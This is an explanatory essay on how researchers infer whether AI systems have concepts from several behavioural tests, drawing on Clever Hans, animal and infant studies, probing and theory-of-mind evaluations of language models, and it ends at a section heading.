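# How researchers infer an AI system's concepts from several behavioural tests

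## What it takes to infer a concept from behaviour

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) often want to know whether a system has a particular concept, such as number, belief or solid object. Nobody can observe a concept directly, so researchers observe the system's behaviour, meaning its answers, choices and predictions, and infer what inside the system produced it. Psychologists have long done the same with infants and animals, who cannot explain themselves in words, and AI researchers have taken much of their method from psychology.

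A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) illustrates why use matters with the rings in a tree stump. An onlooker can count the rings to learn the tree's age, but no part of the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree. A concept is a representation of a kind, property or relation that can serve in many different judgements and inferences. Someone with the concept of a bird can pick out birds, expect a new one to fly off, and store a new fact (birds have feathers) for later use. Many theorists add the generality constraint, under which a system that can represent that the cup is red and that the ball is heavy must also be able to represent that the cup is heavy and that the ball is red.

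Some representations sort things into categories but are not concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds r and l, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on concepts, but they don't need a representation they could reason with to hear it. The encyclopedia ties concepts to conscious deliberation. Animal researchers often require only that responses generalise across a whole category or an abstract relation such as sameness. That standard is more workable for machines because it doesn't involve consciousness, yet it still separates flexible knowledge from reflexive knowledge that shapes only one response.

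Behaviour is evidence of a concept because having the concept makes some behaviour more likely. It is never proof, because different processes can produce the same behaviour, which behavioural scientists call equifinality. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that AI evaluation neglects equifinality by scoring outcomes alone. Martínez describes two ways of catching a ball. A fielder might compute the landing point from the ball's initial position and acceleration and run there, or might run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, which doesn't require representing the landing point. Telling the two fielders apart requires a situation in which their methods lead to different behaviour. If the ball vanishes in mid-flight, only the fielder who has computed the landing point can still run to it.

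### Clever Hans

The standard example of such a test involved Hans, a Berlin horse who was famous in 1904 for answering questions by tapping a forefoot. He seemed to add, read, know the calendar and recognise musical tones, even when his owner, Mr von Osten, was away, which made a deliberate trick look unlikely. Pfungst's main method, reported in *Clever Hans*, was to compare trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. In a separate series, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and compared trials in which the horse could see the questioner with trials in which he could not.

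| Task | Questioner knew the answer, or was in view | Questioner did not know, or was out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Finding a named word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number in blinders | 89% right (56 trials) | 6% right (35 trials) |

The blinder series controlled for the possibility that blinders upset the horse. Hans wore them in both conditions and still answered 89% of questions correctly when the questioner stood in view, so discomfort cannot explain why his accuracy collapsed when the questioner was out of view. An earlier series with smaller blinders shows how an incomplete control can mislead. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten had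 counted such trials as blind, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual signs.

Pfungst then found the signal. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and Hans stopped. Timed with stopwatches, the head movement came an average of 0.45 seconds before observers registered the horse's response. Pfungst got correct answers without even thinking the question, which counted against von Osten's theory that Hans heard questions spoken inwardly. He could also produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part himself and tapped out numbers that 25 people were thinking of. All but two made the same involuntary movements,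 which were seldom as large as a millimetre.

The rival explanation predicted where Hans's success would stop, and it let Pfungst produce the behaviour from the cue alone. Pfungst concluded that Hans could neither read nor count. Strictly, the trials show only that Hans was not counting when he answered. He might have had other abilities that he never showed because he always had an easier method. With scores this close to chance on every task, though, a hidden ability had nothing left to explain. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains of still reviewing animal studies in which the experimenter could cue the animal, because the same person sets up the choice, watches the animal choose and records the result.

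### Rival explanations for an AI system's success

Most of the systems that now raise the question are language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every list using the lists for earlier tokens. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next, such as perhaps 30% for "mat" after "the cat sat on the". A program generates text by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting numbers in the layers to improve its predictions. The model's internal activity is the numbers that the layers compute for a given text.

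A system that learns this way can reach a right answer by routes that a child or a horse would not have. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists several in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. The test items may have been in the training data. If only similar items were, the model can interpolate between their answers. The test may also contain a shortcut, a cue or habit that yields the right answer without the concept. The wording can supply such a cue, much as the questioner's head jerk did. For example, if the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a system can score well while ignoring the question.

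Researchers can rarely identify the cue as clearly as they did with Hans. Mitchell recounts a dispute about infants who watched a wooden shape struggle up a hill while another shape either pushed it up or pushed it back down. In a 2007 study, infants nearly always reached for the helper afterwards, and the experimenters inferred that infants prefer those who help. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants chose the hinderer instead, and when the climber bounced in both, the infants split evenly. Hamlin, the first author of the original study, answered in 2015 that the new scenes might have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, seventeen years after the original study, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

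### Competence, performance and failure

Failures also have rival explanations. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does under the demands of a particular test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms without reference to human knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can succeed without competence, and a competent student may fail because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers apply the distinction almost only to discount successes.

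Researchers can test a language model's grammar in two ways. They can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and instruct it to reply 1 or 2 for the better sentence, or they can skip the instruction and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the more demanding method gave lower scores on tests of grammar, word prediction, analogies and reflective reasoning. The gap was widest in models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers) and less training data. Following an instruction to judge sentences is a separate skill, which a small model can lack even when its predictions follow the rules of grammar.

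Unequal test conditions can mislead in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues had reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. The amount of computation matters too. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can run the same internal step many times before it answers. It had to choose whether "jars" or "glow sticks" were too big in the sentence "I had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few steps it favoured "jars", but after more it settled on "glow sticks".

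The phrase "under ideal conditions" could be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf set two requirements that limit this. The task demand blamed for the failure must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability under test. People can still disagree about whether a demand meets the second requirement. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human scores on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell much further than people's did. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked general analogical ability. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. People can disagree about whether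 counting is part of making an analogy, but researchers can at least supply the counting by other means and see whether the score recovers.

### Whether a test measures what it should

Underlying these disputes is the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test items). About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included any evidence of construct validity, and 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Around a fifth required a particular output format, which can cause a model to fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

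Bean and colleagues also show that an exam that works well for people can be a poor test of a machine. Mathematics exams taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), goes further and describes current models' pattern of successes and failures as unlike that of any natural intelligence.

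Psychology's remedy, called converging operations, dates from the 1950s and uses several measures of the same unobservable thing. *Operationism again* relates Grace's argument that psychologists had thought a single procedure enough to define a concept until work such as Garner, Hake and Eriksen (1956) introduced this approach. *Converging operations revisited* (Proffitt and Bertenthal, 1990), which applies the strategy to infant perception, describes its aim as narrowing down the alternative explanations of a behaviour by logic and experiment. Each test is useful for the explanations it rules out. Pfungst's tests with questioners who didn't know the answer ruled out arithmetic but left open which sense the horse relied on. The blinders pointed to sight, and the deliberate head movements showed that the signal was sufficient.

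Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice of tests. Suppose that a researcher starts with odds of 1:4 that a system has a concept, a probability of 20%, and that a system with the concept is three times likelier to pass each test than one without it. Bayes' rule for updating odds is a multiplication:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with the concept ÷ chance of passing without it)

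If the odds that a system has the concept start at 1:4 and one pass triples them, they become 3:4, or 43%. Three independent passes give 1:4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:4, or 87%. Tests are independent if passing one does not change the chance of passing another, both among systems that have the concept and among systems that lack it. Three tests that share a shortcut are not independent, because a system that has found the shortcut once will use it again. If every system that passes one test passes all three, the second and third passes add no evidence and the odds stay at 3:4. The same can be true of a hundred rewordings of one question. Most real sets of tests fall between full independence and full dependence, and estimating where takes a statistical model.

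A failure is weaker evidence against a concept when the test is hard to pass even with the concept. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing if it has the concept and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Its chances of failing are then 10% and 70%, so a failure lowers odds of 27:4 in favour of the concept to about even. If a harder test has passing chances of 30% and 10%, a pass still triples the odds, but a failure (70% against 90%) only lowers them from 27:4 to 21:4, a probability of 84%.

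### Looking inside the system

Researchers can also record and alter an AI system's internal activity. A probe is a simple model trained to read a piece of information from that activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a probe for truth. Researchers feed a language model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activity in one layer, and train the probe using only those recordings and the labels "true" and "false". If the probe then labels new sentences correctly from their recorded activity, the layer carries information that separates true sentences from false ones.

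Information that researchers can read from a model's internal activity may still be like tree rings, which an onlooker can read but the tree does not use. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information through an intervention, in which they deliberately change the internal activity to see which behaviour changes with it. Pfungst tested the horse in a similar way when he deliberately stooped to see how it would respond. Friedman and Duede cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which such interventions made a model treat a true statement as false, or a false one as true.

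Neither tool shows by itself what the information is about. Most sentences labelled true in a training set are also reasonable and widely believed by experts, so a probe might be detecting either of those properties instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one early truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Probe results therefore need the same cross-checking as those of any other test, and Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers still need to observe behaviour across many settings.

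### When every success counts as mimicry

A researcher who has absorbed all this could become impossible to convince. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro describes a critic who is already committed to the view that a certain kind of thing cannot have an ability. When the thing behaves in a way that would count as evidence in any other case, the critic redescribes the behaviour as imitation. Each of these moves can be legitimate, but together they become a trap when no possible result could change the verdict. Gilestro's main example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that language models lack intelligence because intelligence requires processing meanings and the models process only the form of text. Gilestro objects that, for anyone who accepts both premises, nothing a model does can bear on the conclusion.

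Critics can judge machines against an inflated picture of human performance, a mistake the philosopher Cameron Buckner named anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar, where critics may expect near-perfect accuracy from a network while overlooking the errors people make on the same sentences.

Gilestro asks sceptics to say in advance which measurable result would change their verdict, and to apply the same standard to people and animals. Specific doubts can easily meet this requirement. For example, he examines the claim that a model has merely memorised its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, while a conservative estimate for the text is 4 to 15 terabytes, so the model cannot be a lookup table for all of it. It could still have memorised the items in a particular benchmark, but a researcher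 can check for that with new items. Pfungst's hypothesis would also have met the requirement, because it would have been refuted if the horse had kept answering correctly when it could see nobody who knew the answers.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a mistake to conclude that a system has a capacity because it passed one test, or that it lacks the capacity because it failed one. Anyone who defends a system by blaming every failure on the test's demands should therefore name the demand responsible, say what a second failure would mean, and then retest the system with that demand removed.

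## Flexible and reflexive knowledge

In a 1981 essay, the philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that refuses a food after eating it and falling ill with a person who refuses the food because they believe it is poisonous. Evans thought the rat shows what it has learned only by not eating the food. The person can also warn a friend about it or feed it to an enemy, because a belief can be used in pursuing any goal its owner has. On this description, the person's knowledge is flexible and the rat's is reflexive.

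Evans made this a requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts. He reasoned that having a thought means using separate abilities together, such as thinking of the cup and thinking of something as heavy, and that a person with both abilities can combine them. He exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the cup is a prime number. Ten objects and ten properties give 100 such thoughts. A learner who has the concepts but has met only 20 of the combinations can think the other 80, while a learner who has stored 20 whole responses is limited to those 20.

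### Information cut off from inference

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) uses the term "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of its examples comes from Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of which he had altered to enlarge her pupils. The men found the photograph with larger pupils more attractive but could not say why. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils, but they could do very little with the information. If a man had also noticed that her earlobes were larger, he would still not have concluded that several of her features were larger.

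Beliefs are different because they are, in Stich's phrase, "inferentially promiscuous". Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other. Stich imagines someone who believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if the rule does belong to the grammar, and the person's language system stores it and uses it in every conversation, the person won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, whereas a linguist who also believes that the rule belongs to the grammar will. People can also acquire a belief about almost anything by hearing it from someone trustworthy or reading it off an instrument, but telling people something can't produce a state of their visual system in this way.

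Stich was arguing against Gilbert Harman, who held that perception is inference, starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that the states involved are therefore beliefs. Stich was willing to grant the inference but denied that it made the states beliefs, because a long chain of reasoning inside one specialised system can still contribute to only a few conclusions outside it. Similarly, elaborate computation in a neural network does not make the knowledge behind its answer flexible.

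Elisabeth Camp adds a requirement about when a thinker can use a concept. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) argues that conceptual thought requires the ability to entertain many recombined thoughts without being confronted by the things they are about. Vervet monkeys fall short of this. They have separate alarm calls for different predators, and a monkey that hears the eagle call takes the precautions that suit eagles. Camp (2021) grants that this is a system, but it is a limited one, because each representation independently ties one type of predator to one type of action. Nothing in this behaviour requires a monkey to think about eagles when there is no eagle or alarm call. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, makes a related criticism of experiments on people, which mostly ask them to categorise whatever is in front of them. People also use concepts to work out what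 to do when nothing present prompts the thought, and this use is just as important.

Camp's requirement needs care when applied to a language model, which does nothing until it receives some text. A fair version would require that the model can bring in a concept because the problem calls for it, even though the text neither names nor obviously suggests that concept.

Stich counted conscious access as one of the two marks of belief, along with integration with other beliefs. Researchers who would rather not settle whether a machine is conscious can use Ned Block's notion of access consciousness (1995). Information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. This notion is purely functional, and Block contrasted it with phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Some philosophers doubt that anything could have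 the first without the second, but researchers can test for availability without resolving that question. People with blindsight, for example, have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they often guess correctly when asked what is there. But a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, because the patient can't use the information in planning without a prompt.

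### Tests that need no words

In the same year as Evans's essay, Adams and Dickinson published an experiment suggesting that he underestimated rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, with the lever removed, they made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so that it developed an aversion to it. Finally, they put the lever back but delivered no pellets. Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food.

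Each part of this design, known as outcome devaluation, rules out a rival explanation. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The final stage had no pellets because a rat that pressed and received a nasty pellet could have learned then to stop. The remaining explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The aversion therefore affected their pressing as well as their eating.

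The result depended on the amount of training. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with 100 rewarded presses behind them were sensitive to devaluation, while rats with 500 went on pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call the sensitive kind of behaviour goal-directed and the insensitive kind a habit. (How reliably long training produces habits in people is less clear. De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.)

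Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the two kinds of behaviour correspond to two ways of computing what an action is worth, both of which engineers also build into machines. Say that one press in ten brings a pellet and that the pellet is worth 10 units to the rat. A habit-like learner stores only the result, that a press is worth 1. A goal-directed learner stores the parts and multiplies when it has to choose:

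value of pressing = chance of a pellet × value of a pellet = 0.1 × 10 = 1

Before the illness, the two learners press equally. If the illness lowers the value of a pellet to −5, the goal-directed learner computes 0.1 × −5 = −0.5 and stops. The other learner keeps pressing, because its stored value stays at 1 until further experience of pressing lowers it. Changing one premise, the value of a pellet, therefore separates two learners that could not be told apart by their trained behaviour.

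Human infants show a different kind of gap. Piaget found that infants younger than about eight months do not search for a toy covered with a cloth, and concluded that they do not yet think that hidden objects still exist. In 1985 Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman found that five-month-olds look longer when a screen seems to swing through the place where a hidden box should be. If looking longer reflects an expectation about the box, infants have that expectation months before they can use it to find anything.

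There is evidence against the idea that infants fail to retrieve hidden objects only because they lack the skill to remove a cover. In 1997, Munakata and colleagues trained seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The infants did so more readily when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque screen hid it, although the pulling was the same. But infants of about five months will reach for an object in the dark if the lights go out while they are looking at it, so they can sometimes reach for things they can't see. Munakata proposed that the memory of a hidden object grows stronger with age, and that a weak memory is enough to guide looking but not reaching. Others think the looking comes from a specialised system whose contents are not yet available for planning an action.

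### Four tests for machines

These accounts and experiments suggest four tests for an AI system that gives the right response in one setting. For example, a shop might train a language model on transcripts in which staff refuse refunds on clearance goods, and the model might then refuse them too. It may have learned that clearance sales are final, or it may have learned only to refuse when the word "clearance" appears.

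| Test | What the researcher does | How a system could pass by reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a new task | Asks whether a shopper who is unsure of her size should buy clearance shoes | Advice to check the size first is common in any text about shopping |
| Recombination | Teaches separately that the shop gives vouchers for whatever it will not refund, then asks what a customer can get for clearance shoes | The transcripts may already contain the combination |
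| Revision | Says that clearance goods now fall under the ordinary terms, without mentioning refunds, then submits a refund request | Any notice of a change may prompt the model to say yes |
| Report | Asks what the policy on clearance goods is | The transcripts may contain the sentence |

The new task has to differ from the old one in a way that would expose reliance on a simpler cue. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe an example from animal research. An experimenter shows an animal two identical red shapes, and the animal must then choose a pair of identical blue shapes over a mismatched pair. For years researchers took success as evidence of the concept "same". Young and colleagues then found that certain animals were responding to entropy, a measure of how varied a set of items is. An identical pair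 has lower entropy than a mismatched pair whatever the shapes are, so testing with new shapes doesn't show whether an animal is relying on entropy.

Hadley distinguished grades of recombination in 1994. A system trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" is weakly systematic if it can handle "Mary loves John", since the training sentences already included Mary as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. A quasi-systematic system can do the same inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle a word in a grammatical position that the word never occupied in training, an ability Hadley thought closest to human systematicity. If a system writes fluently, producing such sentences is no evidence of any grade. It has to get their consequences right, such as who will be upset if Mary leaves town.

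Tests often require a lower grade of systematicity than they seem to. SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, tests whether a network can translate phrases like "walk thrice" into sequences of actions. In one version, its designers withheld 98% of the training examples, but the test commands without "and" still appeared in training, eight times each on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version requires only weak systematicity. In a harder version, one word appears only on its own during training, and the network must then interpret it in combinations. According to Vegner and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues argued that simple modelling tricks could produce good scores even on this version without structured representations.

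Researchers can test revision with Adams and Dickinson's design almost unchanged. The researcher delivers the new information separately from the trained response and gives no feedback on the answers, so that the system cannot learn the new response directly. A comparison notice, say about delivery times, serves the same purpose as the free food. If the model starts granting clearance refunds after that notice too, it was reacting to the presence of a notice rather than to the new information about clearance goods. Revision should also change other responses that depend on the same premise. A model that grants the refund but still warns shoppers that clearance sales are final has changed one response but still relies on the old premise for another.

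### Why a correct report is weak evidence

Verbal report is usually the easiest of the four tests to use with people, and it is a fairly good one. Adults will generally say what they believe if asked, and someone who cannot state the rule has often only learned a knack. Speaking also differs from most of the behaviour psychologists study, such as pressing, reaching or looking, so knowledge that people can put into words is not confined to its first use.

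A language model has no such separation, because its developers trained it to produce words. If its training text often followed a question about clearance goods with "all clearance sales are final", then that sentence is the trained response, like the rat's lever press. The model could give it and still approve every refund request. Stich had treated conscious access and inferential integration as properties that beliefs have together. A later essay, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers how a state could have one without the other. In one case, a person is disposed to judge that a principle of grammar holds, and believes that if it does then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. This would be odd in a person but may be ordinary in a language model.

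Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models with a concept would state the rule correctly, and that 85% of models without it would do so too, because the rule is stated in their training text. A correct report then multiplies the odds that a model has the concept by 95/85, or about 1.12, which raises an even chance to 53%. A wrong report multiplies the odds by 5/15, which lowers an even chance to 25%. For a fluent system, a wrong report can therefore be stronger evidence against a concept than a correct report is for it. An animal that cannot speak will also fail to state the rule, but its failure is not evidence that it lacks the concept. Block did not make control of speech a necessary condition of access consciousness, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees could have it.

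Verbal reports also draw on two different abilities, stating that something is so and describing one's own beliefs or reasons. Stich notes that toddlers can agree that something is so before they can answer the question "Do you believe that?". A model that says clearance sales are final has reported a rule. If it adds that it refused a refund because of that rule, it has made a claim about the cause of its own behaviour, but it may only be giving the reason a shop assistant would normally give. A researcher can check by changing the rule and seeing whether the refusal changes along with the explanation.

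Other behaviour is not always a better guide than statements. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* examines people whose statements conflict with their other behaviour. It argues that the states behind both meet the usual standards for belief imperfectly, with verbal states less sophisticated than philosophers have supposed and non-verbal ones more so. For a language model, it is sensible to treat a statement as one more response and to test whether the model can use what it has stated as a premise. If researchers run all four tests as questions and answers in prose, one body of text could supply every answer. The tests would depend less on each other if the model wrote the shop's refund software or filled in its accounts.

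### Abilities and internal models

Philosophers disagree about whether a system that passes all four tests thereby has the concept or has only given good evidence of having it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. EQUATION gets 76% of a test right and LOOK-UP gets 83%, because the formula ignores air resistance. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performing well, so LOOK-UP may understand falling objects better. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, and EQUATION understands them better because it represents how distance depends on time.

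A wider set of tests narrows the dispute. Both programs could be asked about a fall on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. If EQUATION allows its user to change g, the distance it predicts for a two-second fall changes from 19.6 metres to 3.2. LOOK-UP has no such value to change, so it needs new observations. Someone who believes that understanding is an ability can therefore also prefer EQUATION, as long as the relevant abilities include revision. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward for a similar idea, that grasping a system means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

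The dispute isn't fully settled, because a big enough table could hold the answers for the Moon as well. Block described a machine that converses entirely by look-up and argued that it would have no intelligence, however well it conversed. Such a machine is possible only in principle. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a table covering every string of 20 words would need 10^60 entries. Real systems have to compress information, and the more uses a test samples, the less a stored list of answers can explain success. This is a practical reason to accept behaviour as evidence even if one thinks that concepts are mental representations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the default view in cognitive science.

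Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, make much the same distinction for language models. They credit the models with instrumental knowledge, which a system has if it responds successfully across a wide range of tasks, and ask how much worldly knowledge comes with it, meaning knowledge that draws on a model of how things in the world behave. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it gave the right answer every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 was comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works for common phrases and fails for rarer ones. One pair of questions to a model from 2023 cannot establish that, and it is little evidence about current models. But the change of words should have made little difference to a system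 that was simulating the objects.

A model-based account also requires researchers to say which internal states would count as understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes three tiers. Conceptual understanding begins when a model forms a feature, a direction in its internal activity that links many appearances of one thing. A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. A model with principled understanding replaces memorised facts with a mechanism that generates them. The paper's evidence for the third tier includes "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later in training, abruptly begins to get new ones right. Measures of the network's internal complexity fall at about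 the same time, as one would expect if it had replaced memorised answers with a rule.

Their main example of the lowest tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its peak activity only when the bridge is present. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even naming it as the most calorific food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence of a basic conceptual understanding. The feature does respond to an impressive range of inputs, and the intervention shows that it affects what the model writes. But flexible knowledge also requires a range of appropriate uses, and the feature did not contribute to a sound inference in the McDonald's answer. These results don't show whether it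 can help the model reason correctly about the bridge, for example to work out which route a driver should take when the bridge is closed.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the strongest claim about what flexible behaviour requires, arguing in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John" because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts. They treated this link between thoughts, called systematicity, as a property of representations. Vegner and colleagues complain that most later tests of neural networks measure only behaviour, even though they are presented as addressing Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

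On their analysis, how much a behavioural result reveals about a system's representations depends on the test. If a system could pass without recombining anything, neither success nor failure is informative. If the test does require recombination and the system passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations, but proving this would require examining its internals. Finding a system that behaved systematically without such representations would be a major discovery, because it would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A system that fails a sound test may lack the representations or may be unable to use them. For example, one part of a network could hold a well-structured representation that a later part scrambles before the output.

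### A threshold or a matter of degree

Read strictly, Evans's constraint sets a threshold, since a thinker who could not combine a concept with everything suitable would not have it. Few animals would meet that threshold, and possibly few people. *The generality of particular thought* rejects this strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. Stich's view of representation is looser still and sets no minimum. He holds that a state represents something to the extent that its causes and effects resemble those of the corresponding belief. Yildirim and Paul expect worldly knowledge in machines to come in degrees, because detailed simulation takes a lot of computation and coarse knowledge is good enough for most tasks.

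"Partial possession" can mean two things, however, and they call for different experiments. A system may have a weak grasp of a concept in every use, or a firm grasp in only a few. The two explanations of the infants' behaviour differ in the same way. If the infants' memory is weak, strengthening it should improve looking first and searching soon after. If their knowledge is available only for looking, looking can become more reliable while searching doesn't improve. With a machine, a researcher can train the original response further and repeat the other tests at intervals. The results may not improve together, since extra practice at pressing made Adams's rats press with less regard to what they knew about the food.

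## Case: what other people believe

Someone who has the concept of belief understands that people act on what they take to be true, even when they are wrong. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the wider ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states, and have tested children for it since the early 1980s. Their standard test involves a false belief, because a child can answer a question about a true belief from the facts alone. If the milk is in the fridge and Anna believes it is, a child asked where Anna thinks the milk is can answer correctly without thinking about Anna.

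In one common version of the test, called unexpected transfer, John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, closes the box and leaves too. John comes back and wants to play with the cat. The tester asks the child where the cat is and where John will look for it. The first question checks that the child has followed the story. The correct answers are that the cat is in the box and that John will look in the basket. The other common version, unexpected contents, uses a misleading label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside. The child has to say that the bag holds popcorn and that Sam thinks it holds chocolate.

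### Kosinski's true-belief controls

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 tasks of these two kinds. An OpenAI model from January 2022 solved 70% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. The stories were new, so the models could not have memorised them word for word, but a model could still have answered correctly by a shortcut, such as repeating the word on the label.

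Kosinski addressed this in a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), by adding three controls to each story in which the character's belief is true. In one control for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label. In another, the label correctly says "popcorn". In the last, a cousin phones to tell Sam what the bag contains, and Sam believes the cousin. A model that relies on a simple shortcut will get at least one of the four stories wrong:

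| Story | What Sam believes | Shortcut: name what the label says | Shortcut: name what is not in the bag | Shortcut: name what is in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Chocolate | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Sam looks inside | Popcorn | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Label is correct | Popcorn | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Cousin tells Sam | Popcorn | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

He also wrote a second version of each of the four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and for every story he asked about both the contents and the belief. A model had to get all 16 answers right to solve one task.

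The controls greatly lowered the score of davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022. It solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories on his reviewers' advice, and 20% when he also counted the controls. In 16 of the 40 tasks, it answered the false-belief story correctly but failed a matching control. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, solving 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compares GPT-4's performance with that of six-year-olds in a meta-analysis of 178 studies, although studies of children usually score them less strictly.

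Simple rules about labels and contents can't explain GPT-4's score, but more complicated associations might. For example, a model could have learned that when a character "looks inside" something, a later mention of it usually matches the contents. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about the study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tests of associative learning and for the kind of cumulative case that researchers have built with animals.

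### Ullman's small alterations

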